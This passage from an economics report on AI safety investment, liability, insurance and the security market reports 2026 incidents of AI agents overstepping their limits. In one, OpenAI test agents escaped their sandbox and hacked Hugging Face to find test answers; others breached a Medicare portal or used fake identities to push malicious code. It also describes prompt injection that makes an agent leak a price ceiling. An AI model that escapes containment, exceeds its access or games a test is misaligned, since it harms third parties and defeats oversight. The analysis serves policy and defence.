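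Competition also has a second, opposing effect. As more firms enter the market, each sells less and earns less from lower costs, so the target falls. Adding rivals therefore does not reliably make customers invest more.

### Minimum standards and provider liability

A minimum standard for the customers' finished products has no effect if it is at or below their target of 30. If a regulator set the standard at 40, each customer would add 10 more points and the provider would still collect 99. The provider would bear little of the cost, because its fee from each customer would fall by the equivalent of about one point.

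A standard for the provider's model can lower the total cost without making the products safer. Suppose the regulator requires 399 points. The customers cut their own data from 20 points each to 10, and the total cost falls by 100 points. The customers gain 200 and the provider loses 100, as in the earlier calculation. Final safety stays at 30 unless the standard exceeds 899 points, the level at which the provider's data alone meets the customers' target. Tsoy shows that neither kind of standard lowers final safety, but a strict one can make customers give up the model or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider, funded partly by taxes on the firms that benefit, could also cover the cost of the 399 points.

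In Tsoy's basic model, only the customers are liable for accidents. The provider still has some incentive to invest in safety because it can charge higher fees for safer models, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the common warning that a party with no exposure will under-invest. In an extension with token fees, the provider and each customer bargain over the customer's safety effort as well as the price. Moving part of the existing liability to the provider then changes neither side's investment nor its profit. The provider raises its fees enough to cover its new costs.

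If the firms become liable for losses that neither used to pay, preventing accidents becomes more valuable to them, but the product also becomes less profitable, so they sell less and have less reason to invest. Investment rises if better training can prevent most of the newly covered accidents and may fall if it cannot.

### A standard that can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider and a customer who agree how to share revenue. The provider builds in some safety, and the customer adds more. In this model, a weak standard that applies only to the customer can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

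Suppose a provider and its customer split revenue equally, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, final safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Now a regulator requires the customer's product to reach 0.49. If the provider adds nothing, the customer has to supply all 0.49. That costs the customer 0.240, and its share of revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and complies. The provider's earnings rise from 0.1875 to 0.245, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

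Without the standard, the provider would have lost revenue by doing less safety work, because the customer would have added only 0.25 whatever the provider did. With the standard, the provider can do less because the customer has to do the rest of the work needed to meet it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split in which both sides receive something, some weak standard lowers safety in this way. The drop is larger when the provider's share is larger. A standard at or above the unregulated level of 0.5 cannot lower safety.

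Safety standards for both the provider and its customer can raise both firms' profits. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Each firm wanted the other to do more but could not rely on a promise. A legal requirement makes that promise credible, which gives firms a commercial reason to ask for regulation.

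Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The bargaining seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider receives a share of revenue, which the customer's safety spending does not reduce. In Tsoy's, the two sides bargain after the provider has invested and take into account what the customer will have to spend, so a provider that leaves more work to the customer receives a lower fee. Giving Laufer and colleagues' provider a share of the customer's gain after safety costs would remove the backfiring, even with quadratic costs and no competition. A weak standard could then only reduce the gain from investing less in safety.

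A weak standard has no effect in Tsoy's example because each data point costs the customer the same as the last, so the customer adds enough data to reach its target whatever the provider does. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, each further step costs the customer more than the last, and without a standard the customer adds the same amount however little the provider has done.

Neither fee rule describes every contract. A large company may negotiate a price that reflects its compliance costs, while a small one pays the list price. Sacra estimates that Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers, who together provide 26% of its revenue. If a provider's list price did not respond to small customers' safety costs, the provider could more easily leave the safety work to them, so the risk of backfiring is probably greatest for small deployers.

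### Hidden effort, attackers and harm between customers

Tsoy assumes that customers know how much data the provider has collected when they negotiate. Real customers can test a model but can rarely inspect its training. Economists call this problem moral hazard, which Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) define in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* as action that the other party cannot observe. If customers could not judge the provider's effort at all, extra data would not raise its fees, so it would collect none. In the example, each customer would then have to add 29 points, for a total of 1,160. Outside audits and a provider's concern for its reputation would reduce the problem.

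The model also assumes that firms maximise profit, that customers are alike, that regulators enforce standards perfectly and that adopting AI changes a firm's costs only slightly. Not every provider may maximise profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company, as a public benefit corporation, to balancing its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. This allows the company to spend money it would not recover through fees, but does not require it to spend any particular amount.

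More important for security, Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents, explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and does not include attackers who adapt. Doubling the training data could cut a chatbot's accidents by 29% but barely slow somebody trying to hijack an agent, because an attacker looks for the mistakes that remain and repeats whichever one works.

Harm that passes from one customer's agent to another is also missing. The effect of adding it is an inference from Tsoy's formulas, not one of Tsoy's results. Suppose poor training at one firm costs that firm *b*, as before, and also costs every other customer *h*. Each firm's unit cost becomes

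*a + b / (own effective data)^β + the sum of h / (effective data)^β over the other firms*

A firm cannot reduce the last term by training its own agent better. Its training reduces its rivals' costs and makes them stronger competitors, so it now has less reason to invest. Meanwhile, the level of investment that maximises joint profit rises because each firm's data protects all the others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar shortfall in what deployers spend on checking AI systems.

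Customers invest more than the level that maximizes joint profit until *h* exceeds *γb*/2, where *γ* is Tsoy's measure of how similar their products are, and less after that. With *γ* at 0.5, the switch comes when a firm's poor training costs each other customer a quarter of what it costs the firm itself. At that point in the example, the customers' target has fallen from 30 to about 25, and the level that maximizes joint profit has risen from about 5 to about 25 if the customers supply the data themselves.

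When customers do not compete, *γ* is zero, so any harm that passes between them leads them to invest too little in security. The grocery chain and the box-maker, for example, do not take business from each other by having safer agents, so competition does not offset the harm to the other that each ignores.

The provider might make up some of the difference, since its data makes all its customers' agents safer. But it can charge a customer for this protection only if the customer would lose it by refusing the deal. If other firms' agents can harm the grocery chain whether or not it buys the model, the chain will not pay the provider to make those agents safer. The provider also has no direct control over agents built on a rival's model. A minimum standard somewhat above the customers' own target would reduce their combined profit in Tsoy's original model, but could raise it here.

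## Who pays when agents harm outsiders

In this section, security means protecting people and firms from agents that someone else runs. A model provider can charge its customers for safety that they would lose by turning down the deal, but these outsiders have no deal with the provider. They bear any losses they cannot recover from the agent's operator. Liability law determines how much they can recover, and therefore how much of the damage an operator counts when it sets its security budget.

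### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. They escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 28 July OpenAI had found four breached services besides Hugging Face.

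Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and began the clean-up without knowing whose agents were responsible. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own hardware. The company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so the next day, although in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reaching the internet without permission.

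OpenAI spent 3 million GPU hours investigating. Experts who spoke to Forlini valued that computing time at $4 million to $15 million, though some of it may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training and now requires monitoring of tests like the one that went wrong. It had its own reasons to investigate, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's account mentions no payment to Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and for $100 million of computing power for the platform's users to build defences. Neither request was a lawsuit, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out.

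An earlier breach went unreported for much longer. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next day and spent the following days confirming and repairing the flaw, working partly overnight. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

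Australian taxpayers paid for that work. OpenAI apologised and promised a local task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* then judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that take no reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

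In the third case, a public body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran the agents. In late July it was testing models' hacking skills with internet access on and the providers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but a human maintainer refused it.

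AISI found no resulting harm. It worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached. The public therefore paid for AISI's share of the clean-up, while GitHub and the maintainer gave their time. AISI is now tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. Responsibility is harder to assign here than in OpenAI's cases because Anthropic trained the model, AISI chose to remove the filters, and in some runs a configuration error made it seem that the agent could succeed only by exceeding its task.

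### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. A product liability claimant has to show that a product was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires, and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show carelessness. A contract claimant has to show a broken promise and a resulting loss. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue under it, and software suppliers often cap what they will pay at about a year's fees.

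Hugging Face had no contract that covered being hacked by agents in a test, but it would start a negligence claim from an unusually strong position. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors did not run on the test, and found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. A claimant would argue that monitoring was an available precaution that would have worked. OpenAI could reply that it has since improved the monitors using hindsight, so the finding is weak evidence of what they would have caught in July. In an interview with Forlini, Delangue called such monitoring "101", which is an opinion about what reasonable care requires.

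OpenAI's case is also easy because one company ran all the agents, kept the records and published its findings. In the box purchase from earlier sections, the grocery chain overpays by $4,000 after a hidden line on the freight server makes its agent reveal its price ceiling. To recover the money from the server's operator, the chain has to prove several facts, and other firms hold much of the evidence.

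| What the grocery chain has to prove | Who holds the best record |
|---|---|
| The box-maker would have accepted 50 cents | Box-maker |
| The box-maker had learned the ceiling | Box-maker or the attacker |
| The chain's agent disclosed it | Grocery chain and server operator |
| The hidden line caused the disclosure | Grocery chain and model provider |
| A reasonable review would have caught the line | Server operator |

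The fourth fact is probably the hardest to prove, even with complete logs. The logs can show that the agent read the line and then disclosed the ceiling, but the agent might have disclosed it anyway. To test this, the chain could rerun the agent many times with and without the line. Suppose the agent leaks the ceiling in 70 of 100 runs with the line and in 20 of 100 without it. The line then accounts for about 50 of every 70 leaks, or 71%, which should satisfy a civil court that asks whether causation is more likely than not. If the agent leaks in 40 of 100 runs without the line, the share falls to 30 in 70, or 43%, and the chain would lose on this evidence even though the line raised the risk by three quarters. The test also depends on the model provider still offering the same version.

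More principals make this worse. Suppose the chain's agent also used a customs-data server, and an agent there had copied the hidden line into its own replies. Each server's operator could then correctly say that the ceiling would have leaked even without its own mistake. Courts have ways around this. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one shot hit a third man, who could not prove whose it was. California's Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could clear himself. That approach suits two known defendants who were both careless, but it helps much less when the instruction has passed through a dozen firms, some of which took reasonable care and some of which the victim cannot identify. Records of which agent sent each message, and on whose authority, would narrow the list of possible defendants, so whoever controls agents' identities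 will also control some of the evidence.

The attacker is the obvious wrongdoer but can seldom be sued. The operator may argue that the attacker's crime, not its own carelessness, caused the loss, although courts often reject that defence when the crime was foreseeable. The operator may also argue that the chain was careless to let an agent with a confidential price talk to an outside server, and in many places such carelessness would reduce the damages.

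Even a winnable claim may not be worth bringing. An investigation like OpenAI's, which covered more than 7 billion logs, would cost a thousand times what the grocery chain lost. When victims don't sue, liability gives operators less incentive to invest in security. In the Gordon-Loeb example, the operator bore only £200,000 of the £1 million loss and spent nothing on security. If victims could sue for the other £800,000 but recovered only a quarter of it, the operator would expect to bear £400,000 and would spend about £41,000. If they recovered half, it would spend about £73,000, still well short of the £124,000 that the group needs.

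### The law at the end of 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its cybersecurity and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, which makes the test suitable for systems of interacting agents. A manufacturer remains fully liable even if a third party, such as an attacker who exploited the flaw, contributed to the damage. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them.

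The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

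None of this would help the grocery chain, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A shopper whose home agent obeys a hidden instruction and erases the family photographs could have a claim. A company that loses money because an agent leaked a price could not claim under the directive, and neither could Hugging Face for its investigators' bills. Those claims fall under national law on fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made them easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement.

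Firms in the chain's position face a similar difficulty under American law, because courts usually refuse to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses had lost trade when a leak drove residents from the area, and California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The grocery chain's $4,000 overpayment is the same kind of loss. A firm would have a stronger case if an agent had altered its computers.

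Few American rulings on AI concern outsiders, but some address who can be sued. The mother of a boy who died after using a companion chatbot brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In 2025, a Florida federal judge let product liability claims over the app's design proceed, but the parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant says Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A California federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used the software. The ruling lets people who never chose the software sue its supplier, though only under discrimination law.

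*Amazon v. Perplexity*, filed in November 2025, is closer to the Hugging Face incident. Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon with its users' permission but without Amazon's. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to prove unauthorised access and ordered the agent off the site, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold. The American computer intrusion statute requires intentional access. Perplexity meant its agent to enter Amazon's site, whereas OpenAI says its agents acted in ways it did not intend. Forlini says it is unclear whether the law treats such agents' acts as the company's own. Delangue believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and a lack of malice would make a criminal case harder still.

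Regulators can sometimes act when victims are unable to. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the agency demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

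The request for marketing material probably reflects the FTC's powers. The agency can act against deceptive practices, such as promising safeguards that a company does not have, and against unfair practices that cause consumers substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid. A federal appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that careless data security can be unfair. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the agency's main route to recovering money for victims. An FTC settlement is therefore more likely to impose years of audits on the companies than to pay anyone they harmed. The law is also designed around consumers, not firms whose servers an agent has entered.

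### How insurance could put a price on security

An insurer could replace a firm's uncertain liability with a yearly premium that depends on how careful the firm is. Suppose the tool-server operator is liable for the whole £1 million. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss could offer a discount of £276,000 if the operator spent £124,000 on security, and the operator would accept. If the insurer cannot tell a careful operator from a careless one, it charges both the same premium. An insured operator then gains from spending more on security only if the policy leaves it to bear part of the loss.

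The larger obstacle is that many firms may claim at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a £100,000 claim. The expected cost is £1,000 per policy, or £10 million in total. If the claims are independent, the total will nearly always be below £13 million, so the insurer needs a reserve of only about £3 million beyond its premiums. But suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a flaw in it leads them all to claim in the same year. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer could now owe £1 billion. If investors want 8% a year for putting up the £990 million that premiums do not cover, each policy costs an extra £7,920. With independent claims, the extra cost is about £24.

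The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a real loss of this type. A faulty update to one security product disabled millions of Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

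Insurers also have few claims from which to estimate the risk. If an insurer has seen two claims in 200 policy-years, its best estimate of the claim rate is 1% a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. More years of data would normally narrow that range, but customers may change the models behind their agents every few months, and last year's claims would then come from systems they no longer use.

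Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an absolute exclusion for policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. An exclusion leaves the loss with the deployer, or with the victim if the deployer cannot pay. It may also prompt deployers to demand more from their suppliers.

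Others have designed insurance policies for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and offers up to $50 million of cover to firms that meet it. The standard addresses security, data protection, reliability and accountability, and requires outside testers to retest the agent regularly. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on their AIUC-1 certification. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, sells cover against a decline in an AI system's performance. In an example given to the Financial Times, it could pay for losses if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

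Such a company profits from premiums and helps write the test that customers must pass, so it has reason to make the test strict enough to prevent claims but easy enough that it can still sell policies. A liability policy generally pays an outsider only if the policyholder is legally liable. If the grocery chain cannot prove that the hidden line caused the leak, the server operator's insurance will not help it. The chain could buy its own cyber policy, but then the victim would be paying to insure against someone else's carelessness.

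### Which rules favour which technologies

Tsoy finds that moving liability between a provider and its customer changes little, but this depends on the two being able to renegotiate the fee. The liability rule matters more to outsiders because it determines whether they are compensated. It also changes which security products are worth buying.

| Rule | Who pays the victim | Where the cost tends to end up | Technology it favours |
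|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The operator, careful or not | Its owners and customers | Containment; narrower access for agents |
| Shared liability, by degree of fault | Each party at fault pays its share | The parties with the weakest records; victims, if a party is insolvent | Logs; signed messages |
| Shared liability, with each party liable for the whole | Whichever party can pay | Large firms, and partners they can recover from | Identity checks; control over who connects |
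| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | All insured operators, through premiums | Whatever the insurer can check cheaply |

Strict liability gives an operator reason to limit the damage an agent can do, and to use fewer agents where the risk exceeds the profit. It does not reward the operator for keeping records that prove its care. The operator might even prefer to keep no record linking its agent to the harm, unless the court counts the missing record against it, much as the EU directive does with undisclosed evidence. A fault-based rule makes records valuable, but operators may spend the money on documents that look good in court instead of controls that stop attacks.

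When each party can be liable for the whole loss, a large platform has good reason to check every firm that connects to it, since it may have to pay a bankrupt firm's share. The rule gives outsiders a solvent defendant to sue, but it also lets the platform justify excluding small competitors on grounds that regulators will find hard to dispute.

Compulsory insurance can spread a useful technology quickly. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, as a condition of cover. Insurers could easily check that a firm met this requirement, but it is much harder to check whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction. They may therefore settle for asking whether the firm keeps logs and has limited its agent's permissions.

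A common objection to all of these rules is that they favour firms rich enough to bear the costs. A start-up could not spend 3 million GPU hours on one investigation, as OpenAI could. A £50,000 annual audit would take 5% of revenue at a firm with sales of £1 million, but 0.005% at one with sales of £1 billion. Large model providers could therefore support strict liability both because they expect to be careful and because it would drive out some of their competitors.

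But small firms also have an advantage, because they can go bankrupt. An operator with assets of £200,000 cannot lose more than that, even if it is strictly liable for £1 million. It therefore has no more reason to spend on security than one liable for only a fifth of the damage. Exempting small firms from liability would formalise this advantage and leave victims to pay for the firms' growth. Compulsory insurance would remove it, since the premium would reflect the full £1 million, but a firm that no insurer accepted would have to close.

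Lawmakers could reduce the burden by basing the required insurance on what an agent can access instead of the size of the firm. A start-up whose agent only reads public web pages would need little cover, while one whose agent can move money or edit other people's code would need more. For losses too large for any insurer, lawmakers could look to how the United States insures nuclear power. Each plant's operator buys $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator has to contribute to a common fund. The law also caps the industry's total liability, so the public or the victims would bear any losses above the cap.

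Unlike other small producers, developers who supply open-source software outside a commercial activity are exempt from the EU directive. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in that software. A volunteer who maintains a free tool server would therefore owe nothing under the directive, but a firm that sold an agent relying on the server would have a reason to pay for a review of the server's code.

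## What security buyers pay for and who sells it

Liability and insurance give a company reasons to spend on security, and in a large company the chief information security officer (CISO) usually decides what to buy. CISOs mostly buy protection for the company's own agents, data and software. The grocery chain's CISO has a yearly budget and a board that knows little about prompt injection. A product that counts the attacks it blocked each month gives the CISO something to show the board, whether or not those attacks would have done any harm.

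### How much money there is

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises both buyers and sellers of technology, forecasts that companies will spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The forecast covers software that protects AI systems or controls how people use them. The market is still small. The 2026 figure is about 1.3% of the $213 billion that Gartner (2025) estimated for all information security spending in 2025.

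The largest named category in Gartner's forecast for 2027 is AI application security, at $851 million, followed by controls on how staff use AI, at $749 million. AI governance platforms and gateways that check traffic to AI models each account for less than $500 million. Gartner puts the remaining $2.3 billion, almost half the market, under "other", so it is hard to tell from the forecast how much will be spent on making agents safe with one another.

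Estimates of how fast total security budgets are growing differ widely. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) reports that 87% of 100 CISOs surveyed at companies with more than 1,000 employees expected their spending to rise. The survey was done for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in this market and gains if others expect it to grow. But the consulting firm BCG found something similar, with over 80% of about 300 security leaders raising budgets into 2027. The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search were less optimistic in September. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) describes their finding as flat budgets in which AI takes most of the new money, while *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) calls it modest growth. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects growth of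 about 2.5% a year.

These figures can be reconciled because the 87% is a share of companies, not of spending. If 100 companies had equal budgets, and 87 raised theirs by 3% while the other 13 kept theirs level, total spending would grow by 2.6%, which inflation could cancel out. Much of the money for AI would then have to come from other security products. McKinsey expects the share of budgets spent on agentic products to more than triple, to 15%.

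Part of that money will buy AI to defend ordinary systems, a category Gartner's forecast leaves out. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies have sharply raised planned spending on monitoring how employees use AI and on AI models that find vulnerabilities. But some companies have told their security teams to protect AI without new money, according to Alspach's *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (2026). Other security leaders have the money but cannot decide how to spend it, according to Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026).

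### A market for lemons

Indecision is understandable when a buyer cannot tell good products from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how such uncertainty can ruin a market. CyBOK (2024), a body of teaching material on cybersecurity, gives a version of his example in which a town has 20 similar used cars for sale. Ten are good and worth $20,000 each, and ten are "lemons" worth $10,000 each. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, $15,000. The owners of the good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons are left, and the price falls to $10,000.

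The same thing can happen with filters that remove hidden instructions from what an agent reads. Suppose the grocery chain has a 5% chance each year of losing £2 million to an attack through its buying agent. A good filter stops 90% of such attacks, so it is worth £90,000 a year to the chain. It costs the vendor £65,000 to supply, because the vendor has to keep testing it against new attacks. A poor filter stops 30%, is worth £30,000 and costs £20,000 to supply.

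If half the filters on the market are good and the CISO cannot tell which, a filter is worth £60,000 on average. Good vendors cannot cover their costs of £65,000 at that price, so they leave. The chain ends up with a poor filter and shares a gain of £10,000 a year with the vendor, instead of the £25,000 a good filter would have produced. If more than about 58% of the filters were good, the average filter would be worth more than £65,000 and the good vendors would stay.

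The CISO would learn very little from using the filter for a year, because the chain has a 99.5% chance of a year without a successful attack if the filter is good and a 96.5% chance if it is poor. Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, calls security products credence goods, a term economists usually reserve for goods whose quality is hard to judge even after use. A trial before the purchase can also mislead, because a filter that stops 99% of a fixed list of attacks may still fail against an attacker who keeps rewording an instruction until it gets through. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

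Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, applied Akerlof's argument to security products long before AI agents, using encrypted memory sticks as an example. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), based on interviews with more than 100 business and security leaders, attributes ineffective products more to economics than to technology. Interviews can show that buyers feel badly informed, but they can't measure how many products work poorly.

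Venture in Security's *Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons* argues instead that security is a market for "silver bullets", in which neither buyers nor sellers know how well the products work. Forcing vendors to disclose what they know helps buyers in a market for lemons, but it achieves little if the vendors don't know either. The market for agent filters probably has features of both. A vendor knows which tests its filter failed, but it cannot know how the filter will perform against future attacks or with future models.

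A warranty can help a good vendor distinguish itself from poor ones. Suppose a vendor promises to pay the chain's whole £2 million loss if an attack gets through. The promise adds an expected £10,000 a year to the cost of a good filter, bringing it to £75,000, and £70,000 to the cost of a poor one, bringing it to £90,000. A good vendor can then charge less than a poor one. But if the warranty paid less than £1.5 million, the poor filter would still be cheaper to supply.

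Real warranties tend to be much weaker. Woods describes terms that pay $1,000 per machine, up to a limit of $1 million. Under those terms, a company that lost £2 million through one agent on one machine would receive $1,000. *Cyber warranties*, a study of 15 warranties, concludes that they transfer little risk to vendors but force vendors to reveal what their products cannot do.

An independent test would also help, but its results are a public good. If a thorough test of the filters cost £100,000, the £15,000 a year that the chain and a good vendor would gain would not justify it. Across fifty such purchases the gain would be £750,000 a year, but each buyer would prefer that another paid for the test. Without good tests, a CISO is likely to choose familiar suppliers. In an earlier survey, BCG found CISOs increasingly interested in new features from their existing vendors rather than products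 from new ones.

### Who benefits from each product

A CISO has reason to pay for benefits to their own company. The main AI security products differ in how much of their benefit goes to others.

| Product | What it does | Who benefits besides the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of staff AI use | Shows which AI services employees use and blocks confidential data | Customers whose data stays private |
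| Agent identity | Establishes which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions | Firms that deal with the agent |
| Sandboxes | Limit the files, programs and networks an agent can reach | Anyone the agent might otherwise attack |
| Filters | Remove suspicious instructions from what an agent reads | Firms to which the agent would have passed them on |
| Automated testing | Attacks the buyer's agent to find its weaknesses | Other users of the same model, if its provider learns of the flaw |
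| Vulnerability finding | Searches code for flaws | Everyone who runs the code, if a fix is published |

Companies that monitor their staff keep most of the benefit, and Gartner expects spending on this monitoring to grow by 73% in 2027, faster than any other category. This only weakly supports the theory that companies pay most readily for private benefits, because Gartner expects every other category to grow by at least 67%. Despite this spending, staff still commonly use AI without approval, as Geller (2026) reports in *Companies spending more on cybersecurity but still struggling with AI oversight*.

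A sandbox protects the company's own files, but much of its benefit can go to outsiders, as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. Companies may therefore spend too little on containing their agents. Some survey evidence is consistent with this. Erik Bradley of the research firm ETR (2026) said that companies worry about agents with excessive privileges, yet have adopted the control best able to prevent unauthorised actions less widely than any other. Felicis' *CISOs have budget for AI security* identifies control over agents' identities and permissions as the market's most underserved category. Felicis is a venture investor, so it has an interest in finding gaps for start-ups to fill. Difficulty of installation could also explain low adoption just as well as externalities do.

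A filter can make other firms less safe if attackers who fail against the grocery chain move on to a company without one. If the filter's vendor tells the freight server's operator about the hidden line, every firm that uses the server benefits, but the chain's contract gives the vendor no particular reason to do this.

Protection for the whole network has no obvious buyer for the same reason. Suppose 200 companies use the freight server, and a poisoned reply costs each an average of £1,000 a year. A yearly code review that prevented this would cost £60,000 and save the group £200,000. No single company would buy it, and the server's operator bears too little of the loss to buy it either. But a vendor can sell each company a filter for £800 a year, leaving each £200 better off if the filter works perfectly. Together they then spend £160,000 on a problem they could have fixed for £60,000.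 The extra £100,000 is not entirely wasted, because a filter also works on other servers. But the vendor earns far more from 200 filters than it would from one review.

Somebody occasionally pays for the shared measure anyway. In October 2026, researchers working through OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative helped find critical flaws more than a decade old in PHP, a programming language that, according to Zhang and Colby, runs roughly 70% of websites. Any website owner could install the fix without paying for the search. OpenAI gained legitimacy and a demonstration of what its models can do, benefits few other companies could get from repairing PHP.

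### What large vendors buy and absorb

Established security companies have bought many of the start-ups that sell these products. The largest deals of 2025 were for companies with much broader businesses. Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which secures cloud systems, and Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, which controls access to sensitive accounts. Palo Alto presented CyberArk partly as a way to manage what AI agents can reach. Companies that specialize in protecting AI sold for much less. F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI, and CrowdStrike paid about $260 million for Pangea. Palo Alto also bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security.

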